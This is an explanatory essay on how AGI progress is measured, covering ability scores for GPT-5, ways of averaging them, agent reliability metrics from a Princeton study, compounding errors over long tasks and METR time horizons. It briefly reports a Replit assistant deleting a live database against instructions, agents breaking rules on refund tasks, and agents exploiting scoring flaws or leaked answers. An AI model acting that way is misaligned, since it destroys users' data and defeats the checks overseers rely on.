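The test is a list of task descriptions, not a fixed set of questions. Anyone can try the tasks on a new model using the best questions available at the time, and developers cannot simply train their models on an answer key. But two graders may disagree about whether a model has mastered a task, so the score of 57 is an estimate, and a difference of a point or two means little.

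Of the 43 points GPT-5 missed, 22 were in the three memory abilities and 17 were in vision, hearing and speed. It lost the other four in reasoning and general knowledge, and none in mathematics or writing. GPT-5 was therefore close to the standard in school subjects but far below it in memory, perception and speed, which schools assume students already have.

### The zero for memory storage

Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep new information from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues give four points for linking pieces of information, such as a name and a face, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. A tester might ask the model to summarise the ending of a draft novel it was given the day before, or to format a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts.

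A model can answer questions about a very long document while that document is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Ordinary use does not change the numbers inside the network as training does, so nothing from the document remains after the session unless the harness saves it. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means acquiring knowledge and skills from experience after training and keeping them.

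Hendrycks and colleagues call the usual remedies for weak long-term memory "capability contortions", because they use one ability to hide the lack of another. For example, a programmer can put a whole set of files into the context window at the start of every session, but this is expensive and stops working when a project has built up weeks of history. Search tools can supply a fact that the model remembers unreliably, but finding a document is different from having learned from an experience. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that real long-term storage might be an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

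Greg Brockman takes the opposite view, that a scratchpad of notes is good enough if the system can learn from its user. The tasks partly support him. An agent that writes down an address in the morning and looks it up in the evening has recalled the address, and a grader who sees only the answer would have to give the agent credit. To exclude notes, Hendrycks and colleagues would need a rule about how a system remembers, which their task list doesn't contain.

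Notes are much better at preserving facts than skills, however. Suppose a company hires someone who forgets everything overnight but reads an excellent handover file each morning. That person could look up a client's phone number, but would find it much harder to develop a feel for which of the client's complaints are serious. The file would also get longer every day, and the employee would have to decide each evening what to write down for the next day. GPT-6 Astra had a similar problem within a single game, doing far worse when it had to rely on notes it chose to keep. The consultancy Forrester considers Astra a barely competent AGI, but concedes in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that what the model learns "dies with the run".

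### Can strengths make up for a missing ability?

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores, which is equivalent to taking their mean. GPT-5's scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30 percent of the adult standard, with a mean of 57. The trouble is that ten extra points for mathematics would make up for a complete lack of memory. A system could total 90 without being able to remember anything from one day to the next.

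The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is stricter. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, so its geometric mean is zero. If that score rose to 30% and nothing else changed, the arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 60, while the geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54.

Neither number is a satisfactory summary. The arithmetic mean falls only slightly when a system lacks an ability that people use all day. GPT-5's geometric mean is 0, the same as that of a system that scores zero on everything. The geometric mean is also very sensitive near zero. If a grader gave GPT-5 1% for memory storage, its geometric mean would jump to 39.

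Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise that covers a whole range of means. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, the generalised mean is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, so the geometric mean is used there. Setting p to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which lets high scores compensate even less. For a system with two abilities, scored at 90 and 10, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are 50, 30 and 18. If both scores were 50, all three means would be 50.

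Fourati's coherence score is the average of Mₚ as p runs from −1 to 1:

coherence score = ½ ∫₋₁¹ Mₚ dp

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| p = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence score | 7 | 24 |

The arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58 here because Fourati used a slightly different total. The geometric mean is 16 instead of zero because Fourati replaced each zero with a tiny positive number. That number is arbitrary, and one a hundred times larger, though still tiny, would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 25.

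Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that GPT-5's 24% is close to GPT-5 Pro's 18% on ARC-AGI-2, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on another hard reasoning test. This is weak support because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are different quantities. ARC-AGI-2 scores also passed 90% within a year, although no one showed that models had gained long-term memory.

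The choice of tests can matter more than the formula. When Fourati applied the same calculation to 17 ordinary benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%. That is nearly three times GPT-5's score, but the two scores come from different tests, so they don't show that Gemini 3 Pro was nearly three times as close to AGI. The 17 benchmarks cover subjects such as science, coding and reading charts, and none requires a model to remember something for a week. Fourati acknowledges that a combined score doesn't measure abilities that the tests leave out.

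Whether a strength should offset a gap depends on what the missing ability is for. A deaf adult would get almost nothing for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that deaf people lack general intelligence, because reading and sign language can replace hearing in most intellectual work. The strict formulas give an even stranger result when Fourati applies them to the parts of a single ability, because they heavily penalise gaps such as being unable to keep a beat, which many well-educated adults share. GPT-5 transcribed speech perfectly, but its hearing score falls from 60% to almost zero because it scored nothing for rhythm, musical judgement and picking out the sounds within words.

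Long-term memory is harder to replace because most jobs that last longer than a day depend on it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. This is better than relying on any formula because readers can see which ability is missing and judge how much it matters.

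### Google DeepMind's profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's framework from March 2026, also covers ten abilities, though not the same ten, and gives no total score. It calls these abilities faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting a habitual response). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic faculties.

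The 2025 systems would probably do worse on this list than on the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, which gave 30 of its 100 points to general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, where GPT-5 earned 29. Google DeepMind treats factual knowledge as part of memory and makes learning and metacognition separate faculties. It also divides memory more finely. Besides recalling facts and events, a system should remember to do something at the right moment, such as buying milk when it reaches the shop, and should discard outdated information. An agent that relies on notes could easily fail to do the latter, for example by keeping a client's old address next to the new one.

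To evaluate a system, testers first give it a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using private, independently checked questions. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those adults the system outperforms in each faculty. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

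Google DeepMind suggests that a system below the median adult in even one faculty is likely to struggle with some real work, and that one above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many settings. The second standard is much harder to meet than it sounds, because most adults would not meet it. If people's scores in the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People who score well in one faculty tend to score well in others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten, assuming scores follow a bell curve. A system could therefore fall below the median in two or three faculties and still have a profile as even as a typical person's.

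Google DeepMind evaluates the whole system, including its built-in tools, and accepts any method of remembering that works. This avoids the dispute about whether notes are a contortion, but if a system can search the web, a test of what it remembers about history ends up testing its ability to search. Google DeepMind gives the human sample the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer but still doesn't measure memory.

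The larger problem is that many of the tests do not exist yet. Google DeepMind says there are big gaps in the tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and the profiles in its paper are of hypothetical systems.

Late-2026 systems also appear to have no published scores on either framework. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with earlier proposals for testing general intelligence and found that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the proposed dimensions.

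Parts of Astra's profile can be guessed from other tests. GPT-5 lost three points on reasoning, two on discovering rules from examples and one on adapting to feedback. Astra's performance on unfamiliar games suggests it would earn all three. It might still get nothing for avoiding hallucinations, given its 51% hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test. The memory storage score is the most important one to update. That would require working with Astra for several days in the same harness, then testing what it had retained.

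### Is there a single general ability?

Psychologists often use "general intelligence" in a different sense, for the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on the others. The first principal component of test scores is the weighted combination that accounts for the most variation between people. In human data it typically explains 40 to 60% of the variation, and psychologists call it *g*.

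*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looks for the same pattern in AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. On five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, the first component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models. In an earlier study of 591 models and 12 benchmarks, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that it explained 66%. Both figures are above the usual range for humans.

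Krakauer then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis with four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Variation explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Ability may have become less unified when companies began to train models to reason at length. Models such as o1 gained more on difficult mathematics and science, where a long search for the answer helps, than on tests of broad knowledge. This interpretation is plausible, but four models are far too few to establish it. With four, the first component must explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random. The benchmarks were also close to saturation by then. When every model scores within a few points of the maximum, chance affects their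 ranking more, and correlations between tests fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before. Krakauer describes the results as provisional.

The high figure for the earlier models is also less impressive than it looks, because AI models, unlike people who take an intelligence test, are a series of improving products. Later models have more data and computing power than earlier ones and do better at nearly everything, which produces strong correlations between any two tests. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call what they had found "achievement", which is closer to accumulated knowledge than to the ability to solve new problems.

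A strong general factor can exist alongside extremely uneven abilities, because it describes differences between models and not the balance of abilities within one. If every model scores zero for long-term memory, the memory test cannot distinguish them and adds nothing to the statistics. Krakauer concludes that AI models have general intelligence in the strict psychometric sense, but this gives Brockman very little support because the analysis cannot detect a gap that all the models share.

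### Why ability is uneven

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* gives one explanation. According to the paper, models trained to reason can automate work in a field when they already know a lot about it and their answers can be checked exactly during training. In mathematics and programming, a computer can mark millions of attempts, and the developer can train the model on the successful ones. There is no such exact check for comforting a grieving friend or deciding which research question is worth five years of work.

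On this account, the pattern of strengths also reflects what AI companies choose to pay for. Collecting knowledge and building automatic checkers is expensive, so these companies start where they expect a profit. This helps explain why a model can fix a large program but mismanage a simple household project. The program comes with tests, and businesses will pay well for a model that can pass them.

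ARC Prize therefore calls "jagged intelligence" an imprecise term, one that makes the unevenness sound incidental. It argues that the models still depend on training on particular tasks, although they now learn ways of reasoning as well as answers. Human reasoning, it says, is not limited by knowledge of a field.

The complaint is useful because it replaces a vague description with a prediction that models will be strong where companies have trained them with reliable feedback and weak elsewhere. But it overstates the contrast with people. In a classic logic puzzle, people do much better when the rule is about who may drink alcohol in a bar than when a rule with the same logic is about letters and numbers on cards. The paper also dates from April 2026, when no leading model could play ARC Prize's games well. Astra later succeeded at them, which suggests that a model can reason about an unfamiliar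 setting, unless Astra had practised on similar games.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) proposes that the cause lies in abilities that models lack and that training data may barely record. A published proof, for example, shows the steps that worked but usually not the point where its author suspected a mistake and started again. The paper considers metacognition especially important because it lets people recover from mistakes. A worker with the same small chance of an error at every step will almost certainly go wrong on a long enough task. People can do better, at least until they get bored or tired, because they learn as they go, notice mistakes and correct them. They may therefore finish a long task that a machine fails to complete, even if the machine is better at each step.

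Such explanations are difficult to test in large models, because researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires or whether the model carries them out. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) avoids this problem by using a task so simple that every step is known. In the task's lower layer, a network has to add up records on a board to get five sums. In the upper layer, it has to use one of those sums and some information carried over from earlier boards to predict a category on the next board.

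When the network learned the upper task, it also learned the lower one, but unevenly. It could do some of the sums better than others, which explained some but not all of its failures on the upper task. A system that learns only to get final results right may therefore pick up the underlying skills unevenly, as might an accountant who learned the job entirely by predicting the bottom line of other people's reports. Nobody has shown that the same thing happens in a model the size of GPT-5.

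These causes call for different remedies. If a model lacks training on tasks with checkable answers, companies can close the gaps one at a time by building more checkers, and its profile may become more even without any new kind of ability. If the training data leaves something out, developers will have to find a way to record it. Neither remedy would help a model remember how a particular office works, because that information doesn't exist until the model starts work there.

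### Uneven people and human tests

Some researchers reply that human ability is uneven too. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people routinely fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as arithmetic with very large numbers, because evolution and culture have prepared them for a narrow range of problems. The paper concludes that "human-level" does not describe general problem-solving ability in any formal sense, so it cannot serve as a theoretical definition of AGI.

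This is a good argument against treating people as perfectly general, and it fits Yann LeCun's view that human intelligence is specialised. But most definitions of AGI don't require people to be perfectly general. They use people as a reference point because human work and institutions are designed around what people can do. For example, an office that uses a machine to do a worker's job needs it to remember last week's meeting, whether or not that kind of memory is part of intelligence in some universal sense.

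Gaps in human ability are also easier for others to anticipate. Someone who can write a legal brief can almost certainly count the people in a photograph, so employers don't bother to check. *Cognitive Dark Matter* argues that this kind of inference fails with AI because its performance has different causes, so people form badly wrong expectations about what else it can do. An unexpected gap can do more damage than a larger one that people have planned for.

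Counting the abilities that a system has matched also does not measure how close it is to AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a system better than people in 80% of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. A lack of musical judgement may make almost no difference, but a system without continual learning may be unable to do most long-term jobs, and researchers may need a new method to fix this.

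Another objection is that a test designed for people may reveal less about a machine's other abilities than about a person's. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accepted this in the case of exams. The categories can also fit machines poorly. Google DeepMind notes that models take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, and that some AI systems can sense the world with lasers or generate images, which no person can do. Reaction time depends partly on the speed of the network connection, which has nothing to do with intelligence.

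Even if this objection removed vision, hearing and speed from the scoring entirely, GPT-5's score would rise only from 57% to 63% (44 of the remaining 70 points), because most of the points it still lacks are for memory. A machine that does a person's job for a month will have to know in the fourth week what it learned in the first. That is true even if, as critics of human tests could argue, a machine might have no use for remembering things the way people do.

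## Whether systems succeed every time

A benchmark score is usually an average, which shows what share of the tasks a system completed but not whether it would complete the same ones again. An airline that wants an agent to handle refunds needs to know both. If the agent gets nine in ten refunds right but doesn't flag the ones it gets wrong, someone has to check every refund to find the errors.

### Two agents that both score 50%

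Two agents could each score 50% on a benchmark in different ways. Agent A always solves the same half of the tasks and fails the other half, while Agent B has a 50% chance of solving any task each time it tries.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of solving a random task in all of eight attempts | 50% | 0.4% |
| Chance of solving a random task in at least one of eight attempts | 50% | 99.6% |

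A company such as the airline would prefer Agent A, because it could give the agent the tasks it can do and leave the rest to its staff. This wouldn't work with Agent B, which might fail at any task. But Agent B is the better choice when a correct answer is easy to recognise, because someone can keep running it until it succeeds. A mathematician who can check proofs in Lean would therefore prefer Agent B.

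Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts, and pass@k is the chance that it succeeds in at least one. If an agent has the same success rate p on every task, pass^k is pᵏ. At 90% per attempt, the chance of eight successes in a row is about 43% (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

That is the worst case for an agent that averages 90%. Another agent could get the same average by solving the same nine-tenths of the tasks every time and never solving the rest, and its pass^8 would be 90%. Testers have to run the same tasks repeatedly to find out where an agent falls between these extremes, and most published benchmark results don't include repeated runs.

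### Twelve ways to measure reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University did this for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides them into twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
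|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action types | Whether the agent uses the same mix of actions each time |
| | Action order | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether the cost and time stay about the same |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy remains when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much remains when data formats change |
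| | Prompt | How much remains when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent succeeds 80% of the time when it is 80% confident |
| | Discrimination | Whether it is more confident about its successes than its failures |
| | Brier score | How close its confidence is to the actual result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which it breaks no rules |
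| | Harm | How mild the consequences are when it does break one |

Rabanser and colleagues tested the agents on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, where the agent acts as a customer service representative who talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. They left out the other 24 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

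Each agent attempted every task five times. For the robustness tests, the researchers had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details, such as "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also judged whether the agents had broken any rules, so the safety scores depend on another fallible model.

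The formula for outcome consistency is

outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of attempts at task t that succeed. A task that the agent solves half the time contributes 0. A success rate of 0.9 gives (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64, and a success rate of 1 gives 1. A success rate of 0 also gives 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Agent A would therefore score 1 and Agent B would score 0.

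Using five attempts makes an agent look a little more consistent than it is. Five results can't split evenly, so even Agent B would score about 0.2 on average. The first version of the study made agents look less consistent than they were, because a mistake in the formula gave 0 to any task on which the five attempts disagreed. Early press reports used figures from that version. For example, *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* (Kahn, 2026) gives 73% consistency for Claude Opus 4.5.

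### Large gains in accuracy, smaller gains in reliability

The corrected results appear in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Across the two benchmarks, the agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Their overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

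According to Kahn, reliability in the first version of the study by Rabanser and colleagues improved half as fast as accuracy on GAIA and one-seventh as fast on τ-bench. He may have swapped the two benchmarks, because the study found moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. When the researchers added newer models in 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

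Progress differed across the twelve metrics. Calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained common. Most models already handled failing tools and changed formats well. Outcome consistency and discrimination improved much less, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to do a task, so they vary more between attempts.

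Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* provide figures that illustrate the pattern in two recent OpenAI models.

| Metric | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
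| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Compliance | 0.949 | 0.936 |

GPT-5.5 was much better than GPT-5.2 at judging its own work but only slightly more consistent, and it broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks. The GPT-5.2 column may show results with extended reasoning turned off, which would exaggerate the improvement. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, a less controlled setting where the model has to navigate the open web.

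Rewording the instructions had a large effect on some agents. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows that the most reliable agent overall kept only 77% of its accuracy when the instructions were reworded, dropping from 68.5% to about 53%. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and some may have subtly changed the task, but a customer who asks to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" should get the same result.

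Perhaps the most worrying weakness is discrimination, the ability of an agent's confidence to separate its successes from its failures. An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the 30% it got wrong. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The most accurate agent on GAIA, which solved 79.2% of the tasks, scored 0.57, while several much weaker agents scored above 0.7. One plausible reason is that better models have stopped making obvious mistakes, and their remaining mistakes look like successes.

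### Is the gap as large as it looks?

Comparing the two ranges directly is somewhat misleading, because reliability started much closer to its maximum. From the weakest agent to the strongest, the error rate falls from 83% to 20%, or by about three-quarters. The distance from perfect reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.13, or by more than half. Reliability still lags behind, but the gap is much smaller than it looks from the raw ranges.

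An agent that fails consistently also scores well on the consistency metric. On GAIA, the weakest agent solved 12.9% of the tasks and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as the agent that solved 79.2%. Anyone deciding whether to use an agent should therefore also look at pass^k, which counts only repeated success.

Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be separate from accuracy, so it isn't surprising that accuracy can rise when the metrics don't. They reply that two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with, as Agents A and B are. They are right, and this is the best reason to measure reliability. But it doesn't show that reliability has barely improved in the everyday sense of failing less often.

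The results also apply to particular combinations of model and harness. The researchers used one harness for each benchmark. According to Princeton University's *HAL*, the team's leaderboard for agents, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on another benchmark when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. The team also had to close several loopholes in its GAIA harness, including websites where agents could look up the correct answers and a file that contained them.

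### The models of late 2026

The newest models on the Princeton tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all older than GPT-6 Astra. No one appears to have published comparable figures for the late-2026 systems, so the evidence about them is less direct.

The best evidence concerns hallucination. Artificial Analysis tests models on difficult factual questions, and penalises wrong answers but not declining to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either gets wrong or declines to answer. TNW reports that this rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for Astra.

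A model can have a high hallucination rate even when most of its answers are right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gives Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined to answer roughly 9%. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it either got wrong or declined, would be about 57%, worse than Astra's.

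The improvement since 2025 is large. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models of November 2025 scored only slightly above zero on the index, meaning they were wrong almost as often as they were right. A year later, the best model was right more than six times as often as it was wrong. Because the questions are deliberately hard, ordinary users should see fewer errors than these figures suggest.

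Astra's results on ARC Prize's private games also provide some indirect evidence of consistency. With OpenAI's adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, so it must have solved nearly every game nearly every time. But those games are deterministic, unlike customers and websites. Neither result shows how much Astra's success depends on the wording of a request, or how well its confidence predicts its mistakes.

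### How errors add up over many steps

A small error rate can ruin a long task. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, compared this to compound interest in March 2025 (Fortune, 2025). He said that if a model has a 1% error rate and plans over 5,000 steps, the chance that the final answer is right becomes "random".

If any error makes the whole task fail, a system that is 99% accurate at each step has a 0.99ⁿ chance of completing n steps, which is about 37% for 100 steps and practically zero for 5,000. Kahn describes the same effect in a chain of three medical tools. One read mammograms with 90% accuracy, another transcribed doctors' notes with 85% accuracy, and a third made diagnoses with 97% accuracy. Together they were only 74% reliable, the product of the three figures.

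But many errors do not make the whole task fail. A mistake in a doctor's transcribed notes may have nothing to do with the diagnosis, and an agent that mistypes a file name will usually get an error message and try again. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of steps may notice and repair some of them before they do any damage.

| Share of mistakes repaired | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 5,000 steps |
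|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 90% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 95% |

Repairing 99% of mistakes instead of 90% makes little difference to the short task but raises the chance of completing the long one from very low to more than half. An agent's ability to correct itself can therefore matter more than its accuracy at each step. This helps explain how AI could produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with 17 million lines of code, since the proof checker Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow.

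Some mistakes can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite being instructed not to. Noticing the mistake immediately would help only if there were a backup.

The Princeton metrics barely measure recovery, apart from the test with failing tools. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that testers should also measure recoverability in agents that act on the outside world or retain memory. It recommends examining everything an agent does during a task, as well as the final result, because an agent may reach the right answer after doing something dangerous.

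### From "unreliable" to "not AGI"

The argument against AGI from unreliability is that a system with human-level general intelligence should be able to do ordinary intellectual work without supervision. Competent people do routine tasks correctly almost every time and usually know when they are unsure. Today's agents do not meet this standard, so on this view they are not AGI, however difficult the problems they sometimes solve. Basil Halperin, for example, spent three hours babysitting an agent while it moved his playlists. Gary Marcus's definition of AGI explicitly includes the reliability requirement.

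The premise about people is probably true of many routine tasks, but there is little direct evidence for it. The Princeton leaderboard lists only AI agents. To compare them with people, researchers would need to measure how often a customer service worker who handled the same request five times would make the same decision, and how much the wording of the request affected it. They would also need to measure whether workers are less confident about the cases they get wrong, and how serious their errors are. No one seems to have published these measurements for people on these tasks.

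Data on how consistently a person repeats the same task would be hard to collect, because a person remembers the first attempt and a fresh copy of a model doesn't. To limit the effect of memory, researchers could change the names and dates and spread similar requests over several weeks. Giving one request to five different workers would measure disagreement between people, not the consistency of any one of them. Until someone runs such a study, nobody can say whether GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.83 is better or worse than a typical employee's.

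Some critics set a standard that is not based on human performance. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. They concede that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be as hard as the one before.

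Near-perfect reliability is a sensible standard for running an industrial plant but a poor test of general intelligence. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which no individual pilot could guarantee. Airlines approach that rate by using backup systems, checklists and a second person in the cockpit. If a single agent had to meet the same standard alone to count as AGI, people wouldn't qualify as generally intelligent either.

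### Level, generality and self-knowledge

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would reply that reliability is a matter of level, since ENIAC was also unreliable and was still a general-purpose computer. The example of Agents A and B partly supports this. Agent A is perfectly consistent but can't do half of the tasks at all, while Agent B can do every task but succeeds only half the time. Agent B is therefore more general, even though it is less reliable.

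Inconsistent success is weak evidence against generality, because a system that sometimes solves a kind of problem without luck or leaked answers has at least some of the ability the problem requires. It is much stronger evidence that a system doesn't meet OpenAI's charter definition, which requires high autonomy. An employer can't let Agent B handle refunds unsupervised if it sometimes gets them wrong, even if it is capable of getting each one right.

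Poor discrimination is different, because noticing that one is probably wrong is itself an ability. Google DeepMind's framework includes it in metacognition, one of its ten faculties. A system whose confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones would lack that ability, even if it made few mistakes. The 2025 systems were close to chance on some tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 for discrimination on τ-bench, which is better than chance but still far from the maximum of 1.

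### Paying for reliability

An unreliable agent can be part of a reliable system. The system can run the agent several times and take the most common answer, or check each answer and try again if it is wrong. The table assumes an agent that is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are independent.

| Method | Chance of a correct result | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 90% | 1 |
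| Majority vote of five | 99.1% | 5 |
| Majority vote of nine | 99.9% | 9 |
| Up to three attempts with a perfect check | 99.9% | 1.1 |

A good check takes much less computation than voting. Voting also depends on the agent being right more often than wrong. If the agent has a 40% chance of success and all its mistakes lead to the same wrong answer, a majority vote of five lowers that chance to 32%. Copies of one model tend to share misconceptions, so real gains will usually be smaller than those in the table.

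Both methods are fair to people, who also rely on them. Newspapers employ editors, and many companies require a second signature on large payments. The fairest comparison is therefore between a person with the usual checks and an agent with the checks a company could reasonably afford. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews the agent's output, from automation, where the output takes effect immediately. An agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten may be very useful for augmentation but unacceptable for automation.

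Whether this kind of reliability could support a claim about replacing human work depends on the cost of checking. Running an agent nine times may still cost less than a salary, and a program can test another program almost for free. But an agent can't issue a refund nine times and keep the most common result, so it would have to decide before acting. The company still needs a person if only a person can tell whether the decision is right and checking it takes them as long as making it.

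## How long a task systems can finish, and how well they judge

An agent saves more work if it can do a long task before anyone has to check it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures how long a task each agent can finish. Its chart of the results is some of the best-known evidence about AI progress, but it is easy to misread.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has five steps:

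1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. When METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
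3. It runs an agent on every task six times. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.
4. It fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different task lengths.
5. It reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is logistic, which means that it falls in an S shape from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly zero for very long ones. METR puts task length on a logarithmic scale, so going from one minute to ten counts as much as going from ten minutes to a hundred. The formula is

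chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1 ÷ 2.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another problem. METR could not make a long task out of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, because a thousand people could work on them at once.

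METR initially gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could learn to avoid some of its failures but would still find others unpredictable.

METR times people who are new to the project. This is fair to the agents, but people at work usually know the project already. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

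### From one hour to 27 hours

METR expanded its test set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and recalculated many of its estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
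| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
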